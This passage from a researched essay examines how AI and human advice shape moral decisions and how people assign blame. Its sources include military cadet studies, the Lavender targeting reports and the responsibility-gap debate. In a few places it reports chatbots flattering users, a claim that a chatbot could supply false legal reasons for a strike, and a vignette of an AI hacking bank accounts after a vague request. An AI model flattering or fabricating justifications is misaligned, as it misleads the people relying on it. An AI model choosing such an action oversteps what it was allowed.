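If someone chooses 2 on a scale, is advised to choose 5 and ends at 3, she has moved one of the three steps towards the advice, so the advice's weight is one third. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. For a factual estimate, she should split the difference, a weight of one half, if she and her adviser are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Nobody has a comparable standard for how much weight to give advice about how many civilians may die to save soldiers.

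Tossell and colleagues put that question to 62 American military cadets after each had worked with an assistant for three months, an unusually long time. The cadets worked in a simulated command centre as part of a course on military strategy, and their assistants gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly gave 41 cadets a humanoid robot and 21 a human. The cadets then faced a version of Guzmán and colleagues' war dilemma with five possible answers.

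| Answer | What happens | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers die and all the civilians live | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers die and most of the civilians live | 6 million |
| 3 | Both groups share the deaths | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians die and most of the soldiers live | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians die and all the soldiers live | 4 million |

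Each cadet first answered without advice. The assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favours answer 5, and they answered again. Finally, it recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favours answer 1, and they answered a third time.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer: 20 of the 41 with a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human (48%). The median answer rose from 2 to 3 in both groups. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, as did six who had not changed the first time. All 34 moved towards sparing civilians. About two thirds of the cadets ended with their original answer. Of the rest, 19 ended more protective of civilians than they began, and one ended less protective.

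Tossell and colleagues call the second change a "moral rebound", in which people give way to advice and then reassert their own values. But the cadets may have just followed the latest advice. The experiment cannot properly separate these explanations because every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order. A pure rebound would have returned the 30 cadets to their original answers, but 14 of them gave a different final answer. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the researchers kept asking.

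The sample is too small to establish that robots and humans are equally persuasive. The shares of cadets who moved after the first recommendation differ by about one percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly 26 points either way.

The weight of advice would also be hard to interpret here, because the answers are not evenly spaced. On the rounded figures, moving from answer 3 to answer 4 kills more civilians without reducing total deaths, so a cadet who wanted fewer deaths but could not accept answer 5 had good reason to stop at 3. One cadet wrote that killing only civilians "would make me a monster" and chose "the next best option". A cadet who moved from 2 to 3 gave the advice a weight of one third, but may have fully accepted its aim and been willing to pursue it only up to a limit.

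### Machine advice and human advice

Earlier chatbots influenced moral judgements too. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave 767 Americans the switch or the footbridge dilemma, along with a short answer written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT had sometimes argued for sacrificing one person and sometimes against it. Participants' judgements tended to follow the answer they read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without the answer.

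Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advice in any of his four studies. In the first, which used nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone, rule-based advice reliably led to more rule-based choices, but consequence-based advice had little effect. In the second, which used twenty everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice influenced people's decisions. In the third, participants received AI and human advice together. They mostly followed the advice when the two advisers agreed. When the advisers disagreed, participants relied on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed.

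The weak effect of consequence-based advice seems to conflict with the cadet study, where such advice moved almost half the participants. This may be because the cadets could move partway towards the advice, whereas someone deciding whether to sacrifice a person usually has only two options. The findings do agree in part, since the cadets moved more readily towards protecting civilians than away from it.

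Wolff concludes that people use advice as a mental shortcut, whoever gives it. This may be so, but the lack of difference between advisers is weak evidence for it, because people who carefully assessed an argument on its merits would also pay little attention to who had made it. People who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their minds, but this is also weak evidence, because they may have called it helpful after deciding to follow it.

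People's stated views of machines are a poor guide to how much machines influence them. Several cadets with a robot adviser expressed distrust, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Yet the robot-adviser group as a whole changed their answers about as often as the cadets with a human adviser.

### Advice that agrees with the user

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice matches a person's initial answer, because the formula then divides by zero, but such advice can still affect the person. In Holbrook's experiments, people whose answer the robot endorsed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information. A doctor who already leaned towards the man might stop looking for reasons against him once she saw that the ranking favoured him.

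Chatbots often agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven language models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The team also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom talked with a model about a real conflict from their own lives. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Newer models may flatter less, but this preference gives companies a commercial reason to keep some flattery.

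Flattery could matter in professional decisions as well. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, recounts a warning from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). A military adviser on AI told Manson that a chatbot could produce several false reasons why a strike was valid and legal, depending on how someone phrased the question. This is one adviser's observation rather than an experiment, but it suggests why a conversational aid might be riskier than a fixed ranking. The ranking stays the same whatever the doctor hopes to see, but a chatbot will probably supply reasons if she asks it to explain why the man should have the bed.

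### The reasons people give afterwards

The cadets explained their answers after each recommendation. Among those with a robot, the share who cited the total number of deaths fell from 49% after the first recommendation to 22% after the second, while the share who cited protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Cadets never openly deferred to the assistant, for example by saying they were just following it, in more than 8% of explanations. Tossell and colleagues infer that the advice changed how the cadets weighed moral considerations and that the cadets did not obey it unthinkingly.

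The explanations fit that reading, but they would look much the same if the cadets had followed the advice first and found reasons for it later, as Haidt's theory would suggest. Each recommendation stated an aim, which the cadets could give as their reason.

People can defend moral positions they did not choose. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate statements about moral issues in a survey, then used a trick sheet of paper to reverse two of the statements. When the participants read their answers back, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first said.

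A better way to test for rationalisation is to vary whether the advice comes with a reason. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl did this in 2025 and found that people followed a chatbot's advice about as readily without an argument as with one. The same was true when people thought the advice came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, the arguments had little effect on people's decisions, and those who repeat them afterwards may be wrong about why they changed their minds.

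The reasons can still be good. The doctor may follow the ranking without thinking, then consider the case for the man and find it convincing. Her control depends on whether she would change her mind if the case turned out to be weak. If she would have found a reason for whatever the aid recommended, her explanation to the family might be sincere, but it would not describe how she decided.

### Whether moral skill fades

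Someone who relies on advice for years may get worse at judging without it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this moral deskilling, adapting sociologists' term for the loss of craft skills when employers mechanise work. She argues that people need good examples, motivation and plenty of practice in real situations to develop moral skill, and that a classroom or simulator is not enough. In 2015 she asked what wisdom people who had never experienced war could bring to supervising autonomous weapons.

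Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Vallor's argument treats military virtue as a separate kind of virtue that people can acquire only in war. If it were, civilians would have no basis for judging an army's conduct, and most soldiers would see too little war to acquire it. Vallor's model of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Hovd replies that Thompson's family, church and time in the Boy Scouts had probably prepared him to act as he did. Hovd is more concerned about institutions, and sees little ethical problem if knowledge that professionals once held themselves passes into rules and technology, as long as the institution keeps it.

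The objection is convincing about courage but less so about the doctor. A good upbringing may teach her to care about the woman, but it won't teach her to recognize heart failure, and recognizing it is how she would discover a moral reason to doubt the ranking tonight. If she stops examining patients closely because the aid has usually been right, she may lose the ability to notice such reasons even though she cares as much as ever.

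There is some evidence of this kind of loss, although it concerns medical rather than moral skill. In a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they still performed without it afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain part of the drop. The cadet study cannot show whether moral skill fades, because the cadets did not face the dilemma before their three months with an assistant. To find out, researchers would need to test people's unaided moral judgement before and after a long period of relying on advice, and compare them with people who had worked without it.

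### Twenty seconds per target

Hurried approval has also been reported outside experiments. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) gives the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI in the war in Gaza. They said that the army used a program called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible bombing targets, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, just to make sure that the target was male. According to Abraham, the army knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

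If these figures are right, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and the check could have caught very few of these errors. It would reveal an error only when the program had marked a woman, so a man with no connection to either group would have passed the check.

The army disputed this account. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the army's reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts are partly compatible. In both, a program sorts the data and a human approves the result, but they differ over how much checking happens in between. Both could be true, because the army's reply describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did.

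More testimony appeared in September 2026 in the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The film is not fully independent confirmation of the 2024 report, because Abraham also wrote that report and had already published some of the testimony as news. All the soldiers in the film are anonymous because they feared retaliation.

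The army replied that the soldiers had seen too little of the process. i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reports a military official's claim that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees served only in the first. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) gives the army's full response, which states that AI "has never independently selected targets", that Lavender is a database to assist analysts rather than a list of approved targets, and that operational commanders decide whether to strike.

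This reply has some force, since intelligence officers may well not know how commanders weighed the expected harm to civilians. But it also says that authorised intelligence officers identify the targets, which is the stage where an error by Lavender would enter. Later stages would correct that error only if someone there asked again whether the target was really a fighter, and a commander can plan a strike carefully without checking the machine's recommendation in this way.

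The case also involves the army's policy, in addition to any automation bias, which is a tendency in the person using a machine. Abraham reported that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target under such a policy may distrust the program and still do what the army expects. Abraham and Szor emphasise orders and policies, and they conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional, which the army denies.

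Ben Daniel argues in the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that when an army can approve targets in seconds, we can learn very little from a human signature about whom the army is killing or why. The Israeli army said that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day. Ben Daniel objects that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time and so don't address the combined effect of thousands. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports an analysis that found the Lavender program in breach of international humanitarian law. That legal conclusion, like Ben Daniel's argument, depends partly on how the army used the program. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how often they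 rejected one would help settle that question, but the army's published response to the film contains no such figures.

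## Whom people blame when an assisted decision goes wrong

After the woman's death, her family could blame the duty doctor, the medical director, the company that supplied the aid, or the aid itself. If others blame the doctor, she may lose their trust, and perhaps her job, however responsible she herself feels. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how people come to blame someone, but the results of experiments on decisions involving AI seem to contradict one another.

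### The steps to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish blaming a person from judging that an act was wrong. Someone can say that an act is just wrong and admit that she can't say why. It would be much stranger to say that a man deserves blame and then refuse to give grounds, because blame can do him real damage. So they think the findings on moral dumbfounding apply to judgements of wrongness and not to blame. Their path model sets out what people want to know before they blame someone, in the order in which they usually consider it:

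1. Something happened that broke a norm. In the hospital, a patient lost the bed because of a diagnosis she did not have.
2. Someone caused it. If nobody did, people may feel sad or angry but have no one to blame. Whoever caused it must also be able to understand norms and adjust their behaviour, so people blame infants little or not at all. The doctor clearly qualifies, but it is doubtful whether the aid does.
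3. The person acted intentionally or unintentionally. What people ask next depends on the answer.
4. If the act was intentional, people consider the person's reasons. Self-defence or a greater good reduces blame, and a selfish or vengeful motive increases it.
5. If it was unintentional, people ask whether the person had an obligation to prevent it, and then whether they had the capacity to, which means being able to foresee it as well as to stop it.

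How people describe the doctor's act affects which questions they ask about it. She intentionally gave the bed to the man. Someone who describes this as leaving the woman on the ward will consider the doctor's reasons, and having one bed for two patients is a good reason. But the doctor did not intentionally pass over a patient because of a false diagnosis. Someone who describes the act that way will ask what she should and could have done. Her obligation is clear, so her blame depends mostly on how able she was to find the error.

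Whether people think someone could have prevented a harm depends on which alternatives come to mind. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to the possibility of wearing seat belts. If a colleague remarks that one telephone call would have revealed the error, the family may well blame the doctor more, even though the remark doesn't change what she could have done. They may also expect more of the medical director, since people generally hold those higher in an organisation to stronger obligations.

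Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested the model on harms involving generative AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as a faked kidnapping call or the deletion of business data. For each party, the jurors answered yes or no to whether it had caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it, and had the capacity to prevent it. They then divided the fault in percentages. When the answers counted more heavily against one party than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten points only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. The model seems to predict who gets more blame much better than how much they get.

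### Blame that comes before the evidence

In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) describes a less orderly process, in which people react to a harmful event at once and this reaction encourages them to read the evidence in a way that favours blame. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, suggests that people may go back and forth between blame, causes and thoughts of what might have happened instead. Malle and colleagues accept that emotion and error affect blame, but they expect it to stay fairly accurate because people demand grounds for it. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of their model, adds that communities set standards of evidence because blame can harm everyone involved, including the person who expresses it.

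Nguyen's experiment gives each side some support. At the end, most jurors learned a legal rule with a threshold, for example that a victim with half or more of the fault receives nothing, and then divided the fault again. They moved someone across the threshold in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 where jurors had not learned of such a rule. But one juror cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49% while giving the same explanation as before. Another raised a company's fault from 10% to 51%, assuming it had assured the user that his data would be safe, which the story never mentioned. None of the jurors who explained such a change referred to the rule or the money. They look very much as if they chose the verdict first, but there are too few of them to show how common this is.

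### Help from an AI and help from a colleague

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, where an approaching car had right of way. An AI assistant could warn the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, but in some versions it was switched off. Participants rated from −100 to 100 how far they agreed that the driver was responsible for what happened, and did the same for the assistant. When the story ended in a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower with the assistant on than with it off, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

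Longin and colleagues conclude that even an assistant that only informs the driver shares the responsibility. This is true in a relative sense, since people rated the assistant as more responsible when it was on than when it was off. With it off, its rating was 143 points below the driver's. The driver's rating could not exceed 100, so the assistant's was at most −43. Turning the assistant on raised its rating by 47 points, to about 4 at most. On average, people had mostly stopped denying that the AI was responsible for the crash, but they hardly agreed that it was.

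When the driver avoided the crash, people rated the assistant about as responsible as the driver, and 86 points higher than after a crash. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) reports a similar pattern for a robot, which people blamed less when its decision led to harm than when it did not, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of two comparisons. Longin and colleagues note that people also tend to credit human advisers more for good outcomes than they hold them responsible for bad ones.

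Another 194 people read the crash story with a warning system that had no AI. They held this system no more responsible when it was on than when it was off, even though participants thought of both kinds of system as tools. Longin and colleagues also report no effect on the driver's responsibility, but his rating was 17 points lower with the system on, and their margin of error for that difference excludes zero. A working device may slightly reduce how responsible people hold a driver, whether or not it uses AI, but people seem to assign some of the responsibility to the device itself only when it uses AI.

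*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people hold a person more responsible for a team's mistake when their partner is an AI than when it is another human. In four experiments, 1,801 participants considered a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI or a second person. Participants had no information about which member was at fault. Using sliders from 0 to 100, they assigned the first member 7 to 13 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI (a summary table puts the largest difference at 14). About half the participants imagined being that person, and they too accepted more responsibility when their partner was an AI.

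So Longin's result suggests that people would blame the doctor less if she used the aid, and Nyilasy's suggests that they would blame her more. The results are compatible because Longin's team compared a driver who had an AI's help with one who had none, while Nyilasy's compared an AI partner with a human one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would hold the doctor 90% responsible if she had decided alone, 65% if she had followed the aid, and 50% if she had followed a colleague's recommendation. They would then blame her less for following the aid than for deciding alone, but more than for following a colleague.

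The response format also matters. Longin's participants rated the driver and the assistant separately, so they could have held both fully responsible. Nyilasy's participants had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so anyone who thought it absurd to hold software responsible could only move the slider towards the human.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their result to autonomy, since participants thought the AI was less free than a human colleague to make its own decisions. In the experiment that measured perceived autonomy, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect, while beliefs about whether the AI had something like a mind did not account for it. The team did not register its plans in advance, and every story was about bank loans. In the first experiment, people with an AI partner gave themselves 48 points on average, still slightly less than half, but their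 answers varied much more than those of people with a human partner.

Research on self-driving cars shows a similar reversal. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, people blame a car that crashes on its own more than a human driver who causes a comparable crash, but when a car and its driver both fail to prevent a collision, they typically blame the driver more. Nobody yet knows why, or how far this holds outside driving. In bail decisions, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports that people blamed human and AI advisers to a similar degree, perhaps because they saw both as causes of the outcome. Discrimination seems to be an exception, since people are less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does. Bonnefon and colleagues suspect this is because a person might have intended to discriminate, which fits the path model.

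### Who chose the harmful act

A machine's autonomy can also shift blame towards it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had people read about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a conversation with a user. If the user had told the AI to hack the bank, people blamed the user more (87 against 47, on separate scales from 0 to 100). If the user had only asked it to "generate money quickly" and the AI had chosen to hack, they blamed the AI more (74 against 50). When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that a human chose to hack after a vague instruction from an AI, the human's blame rating was 94. People evidently blame whoever chooses the harmful act, and blame a human more than a machine for the same choice. When an aid only ranks patients, the doctor still makes that choice.

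Another of their experiments added the AI's developer, who had failed to test it properly for safety. In the story with the vague request, the user was rated 38 as a cause and 36 for blame, compared with 51 and 50 in the story without a developer. The AI's ratings were only five or six points lower, which could be chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to a story changes how people judge the other humans in it but not how they judge the AI.

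The evidence for this contrast is weak. The two drops for the user were only narrowly statistically significant, and they were not significantly larger than the drops for the AI. The stories also differed in other ways, since the one with a developer left out that the user wanted money for a political campaign and added that he went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. When he had ordered the hacking himself, adding a developer did not significantly reduce how much people blamed him or saw him as a cause. If the result holds up, the woman's family would probably blame the doctor less on learning that the supplier had kept its test results secret, because the doctor had not meant any harm.

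### Where blame for the machine ends up

A court cannot make an AI pay damages. Nguyen's jurors therefore divided the fault twice. They first divided it among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Then they learned that the AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In the first round, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. Jurors who thought the AI systems they use every day could plan or feel were hardly more likely to do so. The table shows three jurors who started with the same division of fault in a case about a leaked manuscript.

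| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, with the AI included | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror transferred the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, much as the law holds employers responsible for what their employees do. If this is the right standard, some of the AI's blame "leaked" to the victim or the user in 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI. But that figure includes jurors like the second, who scaled up the other shares to total 100% without changing her mind about how the victim, company and user compared. In 27% of cases, more blame moved to the victim or user than such rescaling would produce.

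The lower figure is better evidence that jurors redirect blame, but even it may be too high. Every juror had to leave out the AI in the second round, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their answers if asked again with the AI still included. Still, a difference of a few points can cost a victim a lot of money. In American states that reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's own fault, a victim with a $100,000 loss would receive $15,000 less under the third juror's answer than under the first juror's.

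The research closest to the duty doctor's case is *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference in Utrecht. In its two experiments, 780 people read about an AI triage system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. They rated how responsible the AI, the nurse who operated it, the hospital's IT staff and the hospital's board were. Depending on the version, the nurse had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no part once the system was running. Only removing her from the process made a large difference to how participants judged her. They judged her much the same whether she had to authorise decisions or could only step in, although lawyers and regulators often distinguish sharply between the two.

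The second experiment also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. When the system did not meet them, people held the IT staff and the board modestly more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse any less responsible. This seems to conflict with the finding that people blame the user less when the developer was careless. One possible explanation is that people blame a user less when they learn that someone else was involved, and that learning this other party did badly has little further effect. The hospital stories always mentioned the IT staff and the board, and only the quality of the system changed.

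### The moral crumple zone

The nurse's position resembles a moral crumple zone, the term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) for cases in which people wrongly place responsibility on a human who had limited control over an automated system. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, and the nearest human operator takes the blame. This can happen without anyone planning to make the operator a scapegoat.

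One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft when they suddenly had to fly it by hand. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

The concept claims that blame falls on the person and that the person deserves less of it, or none. The experiments test only the first claim, and their support for it is mixed. Nyilasy's participants shifted responsibility towards the human, but Longin's assigned the driver less responsibility when the AI was working.

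The death of Elaine Herzberg is a good test of both claims. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car and had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to wait a second before emergency braking, so that the car would not stop for false alarms. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the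 car, and some months before the crash had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

The board gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It named Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

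The legal outcome fits Elish's description of where blame goes, since the only person convicted was the one nearest to the machine. But the board also criticised Uber severely, and the company reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family. Criminal law may also explain part of the difference, because it is usually easier to prove that one person was careless than that a company committed a crime.

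Vasquez fits the other half of the description less well. She had a brake, a steering wheel and the job of watching the road, and the board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In the path model's terms, she had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent the death. People find it very hard to stay alert while a machine drives well for hours, and Uber did too little about this. That is a reason to blame her less, but hardly a full excuse. The stronger complaint is that the criminal case left out the people who designed her task and the software. The duty doctor is closer to a true crumple zone, because she was doing her job and her screen showed no sign of a problem.

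### From blame to desert

Even if every participant in an experiment blamed the doctor, she might not deserve it, because all they would know about her control and knowledge is what was in the story.

But such experiments can give reasons to distrust particular judgements of blame. A company's carelessness does not depend on how much money the victim stands to lose. If jurors find the company more careless once they learn that a higher share of fault will bring the victim more compensation, an irrelevant fact is influencing them. Members of a hospital inquiry could check their own judgement in a similar way, by asking whether they would have criticised the doctor for not telephoning if the woman had survived on the ward.

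Public opinion also matters in practice, even if it is mistaken. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that people may be less willing to comply with rules that assign responsibility in ways they find arbitrary. But lawmakers who followed public opinion alone would hold the triage nurse just as responsible when the system is badly designed as when it is well designed. Some philosophers would object that she has less real control over a badly designed system and so deserves less blame, and more surveys would not settle whether they are right.

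## Whether anyone is responsible: the responsibility gap and the replies to it

If the duty doctor does not deserve the blame for the woman's death, someone else may, or nobody may. Philosophers call the last possibility a responsibility gap. They disagree about whether such gaps exist, and those who first argued that they do were mostly thinking of machines that act alone.

### The argument for a gap

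Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer is responsible if a machine does not work as specified, and otherwise the operator is, because the manual tells her what to expect and so gives her control. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame unless the candle exploded. Matthias argued that machines that keep learning in use do not fit this pattern. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the building's traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

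In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applies the idea to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people. The more it learns from experience, the less its choices are theirs, much as parents are not responsible for what their grown children do. The commander accepted a risk, as he would with a shell that may land off target. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, he did not control the choice. And no one can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer.

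Put together, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and enough knowledge of what it will do.
2. The designers of a learning machine can neither control nor foresee its particular choices.
3. The people who put it to use cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
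6. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Sparrow adds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thinks society will not give up learning machines, and calls for a legal and moral way to deal with the gap.

The second and third premises look weaker than the rest. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts perform well, but he thinks such statistics do not help settle who is responsible. Yet a doctor who prescribes a drug that seriously harms one patient in a thousand is responsible for taking that risk, even though she cannot say which patient it will harm. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) gives the example of equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Someone who uses it knowing that it is dangerous and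 unpredictable can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

Matthias and Sparrow both considered what would happen if a person made the final choice. Matthias discusses software that looks for lung cancer cells, and the suggestion that an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the software was meant for places without an expert, and "nobody would need the machine" if every machine had one. His objection is weaker now because many decision aids work alongside experts. Sparrow grants that human approval would avoid the problem for some time, but he thinks a version of it remains wherever the person relies on information from a machine. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked as hostile controls the missile, but may have no way to tell that the icon is wrong.

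A final human choice therefore leaves the first and fourth premises unchanged but alters the third. The overseer controls the act, at least in the sense that it happens only if she approves it, and any excuse she has is mainly blameless ignorance. A gap arises only if she relied on the machine reasonably and nobody who built, bought or maintained it was careless. An unforeseeable laboratory error might produce such a case, but an outdated diagnosis that the hospital's medical director knew about would not.

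### More than one gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has conflated several problems, since "responsibility" covers at least four things, each of which can be missing on its own. They add that machines that do not learn can also cause these gaps, and that a large bureaucracy can leave nobody to blame even without AI. The examples in the table are invented.

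| Gap | What is missing | Example with a decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The records office, the supplier and the doctor all take reasonable care, but a false entry gets past them and the woman loses the bed |
| Moral accountability | A person's ability to explain her reasons to others | The woman's daughter asks why the man got the bed, and the doctor can only answer that the aid ranked him first |
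| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A council refuses a benefit claim on the advice of a contractor's software, and the contractor keeps the scoring secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to meet a duty to prevent harm | The supplier's engineers regard errors in hospital records as somebody else's problem |

The public gap arises partly because discretion moves from caseworkers, who meet the people they decide about, to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in some American states' welfare systems.

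Matthias and Sparrow described only the culpability gap. The others are failures to explain or to take care, and somebody may well be to blame for them. If the engineers should have asked what false entries would do and never did, their lack of active responsibility is a reason to blame them, so there is no culpability gap. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a commander can be culpable for killing civilians if he knows that a weapon is unpredictable, has the training to understand what this means, and uses it anyway.

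*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) describes another gap, between people's wish to punish someone and the absence of anyone who deserves it. Danaher cites evidence that people readily see events as the work of an agent, that they punish wrongdoers even when they lose something by doing so, and that they base the punishment more on how blameworthy someone seems than on what would deter others. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to blame. But such punishment is appropriate only for someone who intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent, and often neither the robot nor its makers will meet these conditions.

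Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin have proposed that everyone who uses a self-driving car should pay into a common fund through a tax or compulsory insurance. Such a fund could compensate victims, but it cannot deserve punishment. Danaher also considers making senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. He cites the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know of the crimes. Many people regard that verdict as unjust.

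A strict believer in retribution could reply that there is no gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but he expects that people whose wish to punish goes unsatisfied will be more likely to look for scapegoats or lose trust in the law. He is writing about robots with considerable autonomy, and sees no gap where a person steers the machine by remote control. With decision aids, the danger of scapegoating may even be greater, because there is always a person who took the final action and can be blamed for the system's failure, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

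### Denying the gap, or accepting it

Some writers doubt that responsibility gaps exist, while others think they exist but are not very worrying. Friedman treats these as separate positions in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, and they need separate answers.

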